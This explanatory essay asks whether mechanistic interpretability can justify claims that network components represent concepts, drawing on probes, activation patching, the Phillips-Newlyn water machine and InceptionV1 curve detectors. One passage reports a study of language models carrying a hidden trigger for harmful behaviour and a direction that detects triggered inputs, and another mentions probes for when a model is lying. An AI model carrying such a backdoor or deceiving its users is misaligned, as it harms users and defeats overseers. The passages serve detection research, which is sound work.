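# Can mechanistic interpretability justify the claim that part of a neural network represents a concept?

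## What it means to say that part of a network represents something

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. Developers choose how a network learns, but training sets its many numerical parameters, and nobody specifies what each one is for. Researchers measure and alter parts of the network to find out. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 for work on image classifiers. Some people now use the term only for research that establishes causes inside a network, while others apply it to any study of a network's internals.

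Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often claim that part of a network represents a concept, such as a curve, a person's name or a famous bridge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways of arriving at such a claim. One is reverse engineering, in which researchers divide the network into parts and then work out what each part does. The other is to start with a concept and search the network for a part that corresponds to it. Both methods pair a part with a concept, but it is not obvious what makes a pairing correct.

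### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a score for each label, such as "cat" or "car". Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number that might be 3.2 for one photograph and 0 for the next. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary from input to input.

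A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in a layer. If three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1, then the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head might carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural forward to the verb. Because the parts add their outputs together, researchers can ask what each part contributed to the total (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

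A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that researchers credit with one identifiable piece of computation. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's example, a language model continues "ABABA" with "B" using some attention heads that find an earlier "A" and others that pick up the token after it. Neurons, heads, directions and circuits are all components in the sense that researchers can pick them out and measure them.

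### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons seem to correspond to a single concept, but many do not. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, but rejected the idea because the images they generated to maximize the neuron's activation contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to study, since a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections between meanings.

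The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network keeps track of more properties than it has neurons by representing several properties with the same neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the task depends on three properties of the input. The two neurons are the axes of a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the network can give each property its own direction if the three are 120 degrees apart. When one property is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a later neuron that sets negative totals to zero will discard. When two properties are present at that strength, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well for properties that seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also makes this condition central. Single neurons are harder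 to interpret as a result, because each neuron's activation depends on at least two of the three properties.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that show superposition and found both neurons with a single meaning and polysemantic neurons, which have several. They were unsure how much would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because other researchers have produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

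If concepts do not line up with neurons, they may line up with directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions, or as flat subspaces of a few dimensions, in their activations. In symbols, a layer's activations h for an input are approximately a sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction that goes with one concept and each α is the strength of that concept in the input. On this view, a researcher can measure a concept by reading the activations along its direction, and can strengthen it by adding more of that direction. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues cite enough counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, that they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. It also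 splits into parts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of this kind from the claim that a simple linear reading can get the concepts back out, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a whole family, whose members differ over which representations count as the same.

The equation alone is a weak claim, because any list of 100 numbers can be written as a weighted sum of any 100 independent directions. The substantive claim is that the strengths rise and fall with particular concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes this claim explicit by formally separating concepts from vectors and defining a function that assigns a vector to each concept, and disputes about representation are about that function.

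### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers usually call the things they look for "features", but they use the word both for something inside the network and for something in its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. Olah and colleagues used the first meaning when they wrote that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors". Elhage and colleagues imagined an ideal classifier in which "each neuron would fire only in the presence of a specific visual feature", where the feature is something in the picture. Both groups also use the word in the other sense.

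Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing in the network that does the representing, such as a neuron's activation or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as a dog's head. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. Questions about vehicles and content call for different evidence. A researcher may establish exactly which direction in which layer makes a classifier output "dog" and still not know whether that direction represents dogs or fluffy-looking things.

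Some of this ambiguity remains in more recent definitions. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activations, which is a vehicle, but they also require its activation to predict a given concept and be causally relevant to it. So calling a direction a feature in this sense already makes a claim about its content.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers test such pairings in two main ways. The first is to train a probe, a small model that reads a property off a network's activations. For example, given the activations for thousands of sentences, each labeled by whether its subject is singular or plural, a probe searches for a direction that separates the two groups. But a good score may reflect the probe's own ability to learn. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods lacked proper experimental design and so appeared to extract more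 information from random numbers than from trained networks. A standard safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from the original. If a probe gets 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its high score is very weak evidence that the activations represent the property.

Researchers can also intervene. In activation patching they replace an activation with its value from a different input and observe how the output changes. If someone takes an activation from a run on "The key" and puts it into a run on "The keys", and the model now prefers "is" to "are", then that activation affects the choice of verb. A related method deletes whatever a probe found. If w is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces the activations h with

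h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves a reading of zero along w and changes nothing at right angles to it, and then checks whether the network performs worse.

The two kinds of test can disagree. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head in each, to close brackets in strings such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The experimenters could read three things from the trained networks: how many brackets were open at each point (the depth), how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure, and which open bracket was the most recent. On the harder versions of the task, probe readings of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy.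 Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. In a patching test that supported this result, the experimenters copied activations from an intact run into a corrupted one. This restored nothing before the second layer's attention step and everything after it.

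Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks' behaviour depends far more on the attention link than on the depth and distance directions. But further interventions, on the quantities the attention step uses to compute its links, showed that depth and distance also play a part there. When a deletion does no harm, the network may simply have the same information somewhere else.

Full-sized language models show similar gaps between what can be read from their activations and what affects their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 14B often encodes relations between broader and narrower concepts in a form that a linear method can read, but the directions found by that method only weakly affect the words the model predicts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzes a probe for true and false statements using a sparse autoencoder,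 a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. Deleting features selected by taking into account how active they were changed the model's answers 17.6% of the time, while deleting the features closest to the probe's direction changed them only about a third as often.

### Readable, used, represented

These experiments are relevant to three claims that papers often conflate: that information about a concept can be read from a component, that the network uses this information, and that the component represents the concept.

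Many things carry information that an observer can read off. A tree's rings carry information about its age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but nobody supposes that the tree has a state whose job is to stand for its age. Machine learning also has a thin sense of "representation" that covers any activation between input and output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) accepts a similarly permissive sense for some scientific purposes, while noting that it makes a person's heart rate a representation of their excitement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that such a broad term no longer picks out anything that helps to explain behaviour.

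To show that a network uses the information in a component, researchers must intervene on the component and find the right sort of effect. Yetman gives the example of someone mopping up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. The map would have an effect, but its information about streets would have nothing to do with it. Similarly, a component can affect a network's output without serving as a source of information about the concept. Yetman therefore requires more than a causal effect. The component must carry information about the concept, the network must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable reliable behaviour related to the concept, and the component must have a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but it does not represent ink, because its owner does nothing related to ink.

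This still leaves cases where several candidate concepts fit the same activity. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The activity of these cells correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture. An experimenter who raises a cell's activity changes a quantity that is correlated with all three. The specific downstream effects may favour one candidate, but neither the correlations nor the mere fact that the cell has effects can show which concept it represents.

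Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a representation be capable of being wrong, in addition to the conditions of information and use. Suppose a detector responds to faces and also to electrical sockets that look like faces. It could be described as a face detector that makes mistakes, or as a flawless detector of things that are either faces or such sockets. Its activations are the same under both descriptions, so calling its response to a socket an error requires a standard from outside the activations. Harding, like Baker and colleagues, takes that standard from the task. If the system's job is to recognise people, responding to a socket is a mistake. This standard is harder to apply to language models, which, as Harding observes, are trained in several stages with different objectives.

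One could define "represents" as "predicts and affects", much as Barez and colleagues define a feature. This definition has the advantage of being testable, but it lets a single component count as representing edges, boundaries and textures all at once. It also leaves no room for a component to misrepresent anything, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to explain why a network fails.

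### From numbers to concepts

The choice matters when the concepts concern what an AI system knows or intends. Azaria and Mitchell found that probes could classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and titled their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts a reply by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. They identified problems with how such probes generalise to new data and argued that a state is a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits the belief.

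Barez and colleagues discuss a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of language models with a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activations for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers "no". Given one triggered input and one ordinary input, the resulting direction scored the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of input lie so far apart in the activations that many directions would separate them. This would explain the result without assuming that the direction represents the model's intention to do harm, tempting as that interpretation is. The detector may still be a good alarm, since an alarm only needs the difference to be readable from the activations,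 but telling a regulator that the model intends harm is a much stronger claim.

The direction's literal properties are its value for each input, such as 3.2, and its effects on the output when someone changes it. It can be related to concepts such as harm, truth or intention only through a rule that pairs those values and effects with concepts, which philosophers call instantiation under an interpretation. People can write many such rules for the same direction, so anyone who says what it represents needs a reason for choosing one rule over the others.

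## A water machine read as an economy: having a property only under an interpretation

Philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what such a rule is, mostly by thinking about scientific models. One of their examples is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of tanks, pipes and valves that the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn designed around 1950 to show how money moves through an economy. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *The turn of the valve*, tell a story about it. It is 1953, and the American company Wrigley's has announced that it will stop importing chicle gum from Guatemala. Economists at Guatemala's central bank want to know what this will do to the economy, so they adjust the machine to match local conditions, let the water settle and close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" starts to fall. Water rises in a tank marked "surplus balances", and a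 graph marked "interest rates" drops. (Records show that the bank bought a machine but not what it did with it, so the story is partly invented.)

Only water moved, and yet the economists learned something about incomes, or thought they had.

### Flows of water, flows of money

The machine's literal properties are hydraulic. Two litres of water a minute run through a certain pipe, and they would do so whether or not anyone had heard of economics. The machine has no treasury and collects no taxes. To explain how it can have economic properties all the same, Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, define an interpretation. Take an object X, such as the machine, with a set of features X₁ to Xₙ, and a domain Z, such as the economy, with a set of features Z₁ to Zₘ. An interpretation I is a one-to-one mapping from the X-features to the Z-features. For quantities it also contains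 a scale, such as one litre of water to one million units of a model currency. A model is then an ordered pair:

M = (X, I)

The plumbing alone is therefore not a model, and the same plumbing with a different interpretation is a different model.

To instantiate a feature is simply to have it. Nguyen and Frigg add a second way of having a feature, which they call instantiation under an interpretation, or I-instantiation:

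M I-instantiates Zⱼ if and only if X instantiates an Xᵢ that I maps onto Zⱼ.

If the features are quantities, I must pair their values as well. Suppose that I pairs the flow through one pipe with the treasury's receipts. When two litres a minute run through the pipe, the machine I-instantiates receipts of two million. When the flow drops to one and a half litres, it I-instantiates receipts of one and a half million. (The interpretation also has to settle what a minute of running time stands for.)

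The 2017 paper treats quantities more carefully by separating a variable, such as the flow through the second valve, from its value, such as 2.1 litres. An interpretation must pair variables with variables and all-or-nothing features with all-or-nothing features. It must also include, for each pair of variables, a function that converts values of one into values of the other. Phillips gave such a function when he let one cubic inch of water stand for a hundred tons of a commodity. His conversions are proportional, but the definition does not require that.

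The sentence "the machine's interest rate fell" is false if taken literally. Frigg and Nguyen compare it to "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221b Baker Street", which is correct given the stories. They only need the interpretation to determine when such a sentence is correct, so they do not choose between theories of how it can be true.

An interpretation usually covers only some of an object's features. In the water machine, a motor pumps water to the top and gravity brings it back down. The water wouldn't flow without them, but neither corresponds to anything in an economy. Similarly, deleting part of a neural network could ruin the network's output even if that part doesn't represent anything.

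### From the machine to Guatemala

An interpretation alone makes the machine a model of an economy in general, but not of Guatemala's economy in particular. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell's model portrays an ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, even though no ether exists. Nguyen and Frigg give four conditions that link a model to an actual target: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. They call their account DEKI, after the conditions' initials.

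Denotation is the relation between a name and what it names. Sartori (2026), defending the account in *Representation and Artefactualism*, points out that stipulation alone can establish this relation. The machine denotes the Guatemalan economy because its users say it does, and it gets its reference from the words "Guatemalan economy".

Exemplification explains why some features of a model matter and others do not. An object exemplifies a feature if it both has the feature and refers to it. A paint shop's sample card may be royal blue, rectangular and ten grams in weight, but in the shop it refers only to the colour. In a geometry class, the same card could exemplify being rectangular. The context must pick out the feature, and people must be able to detect it, so a card too small to see exemplifies no colour in the shop. The machine does not literally have economic features, so Nguyen and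 Frigg replace instantiation with I-instantiation in this definition. A model need not exemplify everything it I-instantiates. For example, a small white pipe in the machine's lower right corner carries a flow that nobody can see. The interpretation covers this flow, but it plays no part in what people learn from the machine.

A key translates the features that a model exemplifies into features that its target might have. The need for one is clearest in ship design, where engineers tow a small model through a tank to find out how powerful the real ship's engine must be. Take a 1:100 model of an ocean liner that has to sail at 20 knots. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude realised that a hull's total resistance has two main parts, friction with the water and the resistance that comes from making waves. By dragging planks of different lengths and finishes through a tank in Torquay,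 he arrived at a formula for the friction,

R = f S V^1.825

where S is the area of hull under water, V is the speed and f depends on the hull's roughness and length. An engineer can therefore measure the model's total resistance, subtract the friction that the formula gives, and treat the remainder as wave-making resistance.

Froude found that a ship and its scale model make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths. The ship is 100 times longer, so the model must move at 2 knots to represent the ship at 20. At those speeds, wave-making resistance is proportional to the amount of water each hull displaces. Displacement grows with the cube of length, so the ship's wave-making resistance is a million times the model's. Suppose the model's total resistance in the tank is 1.6 newtons and the formula gives 1.3 newtons of friction. The remaining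 0.3 newtons correspond to 300,000 newtons for the ship, to which the engineer adds the ship's own friction. Multiplying by the length scale of 100 would have given only 30 newtons.

Other keys are much simpler. Users of the Phillips-Newlyn machine knew it was imprecise, so they could turn an exact interest rate into a range of 4% either side. The key for litmus paper is a convention that pairs colours with degrees of acidity. Unlike an interpretation, a key does not have to be one-to-one.

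Imputation, the last step, is the claim that the target really has the features that come out of the key. With M = (X, I), M represents a target T if and only if:

1. M denotes T, and its parts may stand for parts of T as well.
2. M exemplifies features Z₁ to Zₘ.
3. M has a key K that associates these with features Y₁ to Yₗ.
4. M imputes at least one of the features Y₁ to Yₗ to T.

None of these conditions requires the target to have the features imputed to it, so a model that is wrong about everything still represents its target, though badly. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord objected that the account therefore cannot tell justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen (2022) reject this criticism in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*. Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, credits Frigg and Nguyen with distinguishing derivational correctness from factual correctness.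 Derivational correctness requires reading the model properly, with the right scale and key. Factual correctness depends on whether the target has the features, so an economist could read every gauge correctly and still be wrong about Guatemala's economy. The evidence that the target has those features has to come from outside the model.

### Why the interpretation is cheap

Phillips and Newlyn could interpret their machine however they liked. Frigg and Nguyen accept this: "In principle any O can be any model", where O is the material object. They point out that someone could treat the reservoirs as schools and universities and the water as students, which would make the machine a model of an education system. Experiments on the pipes therefore could not show that the water represents money rather than students.

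They deny that this makes modelling arbitrary, because people can't choose what follows from an interpretation once they have adopted it. If a tank stands for foreign-owned balances and a litre for a trillion pounds, three litres in the tank mean three trillion pounds, even if the economists wanted a different result.

The following extension to neural networks is not theirs. Suppose an interpretation I pairs the activation of a neuron in an image classifier with the strength of a curve in the picture. If the activation is 3.2, the neuron I-instantiates a curve of strength 3.2. If I instead pairs the activation with the price of chicle gum, the neuron I-instantiates a price of 3.2. Both statements are true by definition. The same freedom to choose an interpretation also troubles philosophers who ask what a physical system computes. But interpretability researchers who say that a neuron detects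 curves mean to report a discovery about which they could have been mistaken, and I-instantiation alone cannot justify that kind of claim.

It does show where a mistake could occur. In the earlier example of superposition, the reading along a property's direction is only 0.5 when the property has strength 1 and a second property is present at the same strength. The reading is also 0.5 when the property occurs alone at strength 0.5. So no function of the reading gives the right strength in both cases. If the mapping pairs a reading of 0.5 with a strength of 0.5, the layer I-instantiates a strength of 0.5 whatever the picture contains. An error can arise only when someone imputes that strength to the picture.

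The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars doesn't meet the one-to-one requirement if its activation is mapped to both categories separately. A researcher can instead map the activation to the single odd category "cat or car front", or give up on the neuron and look for other features to map, such as directions. The linear representation hypothesis supports the second option.

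The Phillips-Newlyn machine often dripped water onto the floor. People at first regarded this as a technical fault, but some economists later interpreted the leak as money escaping into the black economy. That was a clever and harmless use of a teaching aid. But suppose researchers claim that a neuron detects curves, find that it also responds to hair, and then say that it detects curves and hair. If they can change the mapping after every surprise, no observation can count against their claim.

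### Three relations called representation

When a neural network is involved, people use "represents" for at least three relations, and they differ in who or what fixes the mapping.

A scientist can use a whole network as a model of something in the world. Dermatologists might treat a network that classifies photographs of moles as a model of how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. They choose what the network stands for, as Phillips did with his machine, and have to check its results against real moles.

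A component can also represent something for the network it belongs to. Suppose that a direction in a language model carries the information that a sentence's subject is plural, and that later layers use this information to choose the verb. No engineer assigned that meaning to the direction. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), calls the network itself, rather than the human inquirer, the user of what it has learned. The word "user" is a stretch, since a layer cannot agree to a convention as economists can. If the direction does map onto plural subjects, facts about the network and its task must determine that mapping.

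A circuit diagram, which is a researcher's model of the network, easily meets the DEKI conditions. The diagram denotes the network, and its boxes denote attention heads. It exemplifies a pattern of connections. The key turns an arrow between two boxes into a prediction, for instance that replacing the first head's activation will change the second head's output. The researcher imputes that behaviour to the network, and an experiment can show that the network does not behave that way.

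Stipulation and discovery are also easiest to confuse in circuit diagrams. A researcher who labels a box "subject is plural" can decide what the label means, but drawing the diagram provides no evidence that the corresponding attention head represents plurality for the network.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes a similar confusion between explaining a network and explaining the world. Neuroscientists and AI researchers mostly use "representation" in a functional sense, for a pattern of activity that has identifiable effects on behaviour. Philosophers of science use it in a relational sense, for a model that stands for a target. Duede illustrates the confusion with a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat that a compound takes in or gives off as it forms. Its developers reported that activations in the first layer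 group chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, while those in later layers have more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede objects that the patterns are facts about how the network processes data, and that reading them as chemistry assumes what needs to be shown.

### Can a network be a model of the world?

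Philosophers of science have argued mainly about the scientist's use of a network as a model. Florian Boge raised doubts about this use in 2022. According to Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), Boge holds that a network's internal quantities are ambiguous at best and meaningless at worst. In a simple linear model that predicts blood pressure from age and body weight, the coefficient for age is the change in the prediction for each extra year if body weight stays the same. A deep network has millions of weights in nested functions, and no single weight can be read that way.

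Sullivan replies that a model can represent its target without resembling it. In 1971 Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation on a checkerboard, where people moved according to a single preference for having some neighbours like themselves. No real city works like that, but with a suitable key the model supports the claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference of this sort. Similarly, a viewer can learn as much about a face from a photograph with inverted colours as from the original, provided they know to invert the colours back.

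Sullivan's main example is a network that detects skin cancer. Getting from its weights to a claim about moles takes two steps. First, an interpretability method converts the weights into features that people can understand, such as differences in pigmentation, and shows which of them contributed most to a classification. An interpretation then connects those features to actual moles and yields the cautious claim that such differences may indicate melanoma. Sullivan admits that the right mapping may be unknown for a given network. The interpretability method is itself an idealised model, so it can also fail.

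Kieval objects that scientists who use networks for prediction generally don't do any of this. They run the network and draw conclusions from its output, without shared norms for interpreting what happens inside it. Probes and activation patching could supply an interpretation after the fact, but Kieval considers them "directed at the wrong target". They can show that a network uses information about some feature and that this information helps it predict accurately, but this need not give scientists a representation they can use to reason about the world. Kieval would rather look for the link in a network's architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is built so that its estimated distances between amino acids must obey the triangle inequality, as real distances do. A design choice like this gives scientists some reason to trust that the network has picked up real structure,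 even if they can't say what any part of it means. Kieval leaves aside networks that serve as models of the brain, which raise different questions.

This objection does less harm to mechanistic interpretability than it might appear. Someone who claims that an attention head carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject is trying to explain the network, so the network is the right target. Kieval's point applies when they also draw conclusions about the world. For example, someone who has shown that a classifier relies on pigmentation still needs evidence about moles to show that pigmentation is a good sign of melanoma.

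Duede's challenge is more direct. Duede accepts that networks represent their targets, because their inputs and outputs stand for things such as a person's height and weight. But Duede denies that anyone has good reason to believe, in general, that the units and layers in between stand for individual aspects of the target. One of Duede's arguments concerns heat maps, which researchers use to show which parts of an image matter to a classifier. A map may highlight an eagle's beak and white head, which suggests that the network recognises eagles by those parts. But the network might be relying on statistical shortcuts, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs, and it is notoriously hard to tell when this is happening. Inactive units may also matter as much as active ones. Duede also argues that each unit's role is an accident of training. Retraining the network would change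 what every unit contributes, so Duede sees no reason to expect a unit to have a specifiable meaning.

The argument from accidents of training seems weak. A notebook page records a phone number even if it is an accident that the number was written on that page. The argument from heat maps is stronger, because choosing between the competing readings would take an experiment in which they predict different outputs, rather than more maps of the same kind. Duede argues against a general presumption in favour of detailed representation, which leaves open whether such experiments could justify a claim about a particular component.

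### Five questions about a mapping

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The water machine example suggests five questions to ask about this claim and others like it.

1. What is the literal property? Here it is the value of the direction at some position in the text, together with the change in the output when someone alters that value.
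2. What is the mapping? It might pair positive values with "plural" and negative values with "singular". The label "plural direction" is not enough, because it leaves open what a value near zero means and whether a value of 6 differs from a value of 3.
3. What fixes the mapping? Phillips's word was enough for the machine. For the direction, the answer has to lie in facts about the network, such as what later layers do with the value or what training rewarded.
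4. What result would have shown the mapping wrong? The researcher might raise the value for "The key" and find that the model still prefers "is" to "are". To be a real test, the researcher has to name the result in advance, or a failure may end up like the leak, as one more thing that the mapping covers.
5. Which rival mapping fits as well? The direction might instead track whether the noun ends in "s". The two mappings agree about keys and disagree about buses and children, so "The bus" and "The children" would be better test sentences than "The key" and "The keys".

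## Curve and car detectors in an image classifier: which concept is it?

*Zoom In*, the 2020 study in which Olah and colleagues described the neuron for cats and car fronts, was an early and unusually thorough attempt to defend a mapping by experiment. It examined InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The classifier was not specifically trained to detect curves, yet ten neurons in an early layer seemed to detect them, each at a different angle.

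Many researchers doubted claims of this kind, and some thought that image classifiers relied mostly on texture. Olah and colleagues remarked that people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". They offered seven arguments that the ten neurons detected curves, and two follow-up studies added detail.

### The evidence for curves

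One argument used optimised images, which the researchers made by adjusting an image's pixels until a neuron's activation was as high as possible. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers also optimised for variety. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so curves do cause these neurons to activate. But the method finds only what activates a neuron most, and the neuron might also respond weakly to something quite different. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, adds that the images vary with the starting image and the random seed, and that people tend to find in them the concepts they expect.

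In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined how one of the ten neurons, number 379, responded to ordinary photographs. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a good curve, an imperfect one, none, or one facing the wrong way. High activations were associated with curves, but they were rare. The neuron was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly contained no curve that Cammarata had noticed.

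How much this matters depends on whether one counts images or adds up their activations. One image with an activation of 900 contributes as much to the total as ninety images with an activation of 10. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of neuron 379's total activation. Cammarata and colleagues suspected that the rest was partly labelling error. They multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the neuron's weights, turned the result into a picture, and found faint curves in images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting curves. That may be true, but the neuron's weights lie along a curve, so a picture made from them may well show one whatever the photograph contains. Counting all such cases as successes also comes close to what the economists did when they interpreted the water machine's leak as the black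 economy.

Artificial drawings provide a better test, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in them. Simple drawn curves raised neuron 379's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. These drawings contained no clocks, so this is strong evidence against the clock interpretation. Colour and brightness made little difference. The experimenters then drew sharp angles to test whether the neuron would respond to any shape with the right orientation. It responded to an angle when one of the arms lined up with part of the preferred curve, and responded more as they rounded the corner. But barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, which makes its exact value hard to interpret.

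When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of the ten neurons, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. The ten neurons therefore probably all detect the same kind of thing, though the test doesn't show what that thing is.

The remaining arguments concern the neuron's connections. Each curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the shape of its preferred curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite direction. Detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in later layers take input from the neuron. The incoming weights explain why the neuron responds as it does, though many smaller ones remain unexplained. Olah (2020) writes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons", so the explanation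 also depends on having labelled the neighbouring neurons correctly.

Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the handmade neurons respond to drawn curves of various sizes and angles approximately as InceptionV1's neurons do. This shows that the algorithm is enough to produce those responses. Showing that InceptionV1 produces them in the same way requires further evidence, and InceptionV1's weights provide some.

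Olah and colleagues conceded that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else. But the methods have different weaknesses and still give the same answer, so it is hard to believe that the neurons have nothing to do with curves.

### A car made of parts

The car detector is a single neuron in a later layer. Its weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) also lists the car's body. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs, instead of keeping an equally pure car detector. This is an example of superposition.

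The windows and wheels are where a person would expect them on a car, but the weights support the label "car" only if the earlier neurons detect windows and wheels. A supposed wheel detector might respond to any dark circle. The arrangement also fits buses and vans. A photograph of a bicycle leaning against a wall below a window would help to distinguish a car detector from a detector of wheels below windows, but *Zoom In* reports no such test.

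### The disjunction problem

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to dogs and also responds to fluffy slippers. It could represent dogs, in which case its response to slippers is an error. It could also represent fluffiness, or "dog or fluffy slipper", and in either case both responses are correct.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this puzzle to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it, and a horse in bad light sometimes causes the same state that dogs cause. The state then represents "dog or horse in bad light", so responding to the horse is never a mistake. The face detector that responds to electrical sockets raises the same difficulty. Each response also has a chain of causes, since a dog reflects light, the light reaches a camera, and the camera records pixels. A neuron that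 responds to the dog also responds to the light and the pixels, so its response alone doesn't show which of them it represents.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to settle what a state represents, and they give different results for the slipper case.

Informational accounts use probabilities to determine what a state represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that there is a dog only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of a dog given that state is 1. The neuron fails this test for dogs because it also fires for fluffy slippers, but it passes for "dog or fluffy slipper", so on the strict definition it carries information about the disjunction. A looser definition requires only that the state raise the probability of a dog, but the neuron's firing also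 raises the probability of something fluffy, so this definition doesn't single out dogs either.

The probabilities also depend on which pictures one uses. Suppose the neuron responds to 90% of dogs and 90% of fluffy slippers. In a collection of 1,000 dogs and 50 slippers, it responds to 900 dogs and 45 slippers, so about 95% of its responses are to dogs. In a shoe catalogue with 10 dogs and 500 slippers, the figure is about 2%. The neuron is the same in both cases, so it would be odd if what it represents depended on the collection.

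Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra" only because zebras do. For the neuron, one could try to remove its response to dogs or to slippers and see whether the other response survives. Adding weights that require a snout would stop the response to slippers and keep the response to dogs, which suggests that the response to dogs is more basic. But adding weights that block the response whenever there is a snout would do the opposite. Unless there is a reason to prefer one of these edits, the test can't show which response depends on the other.

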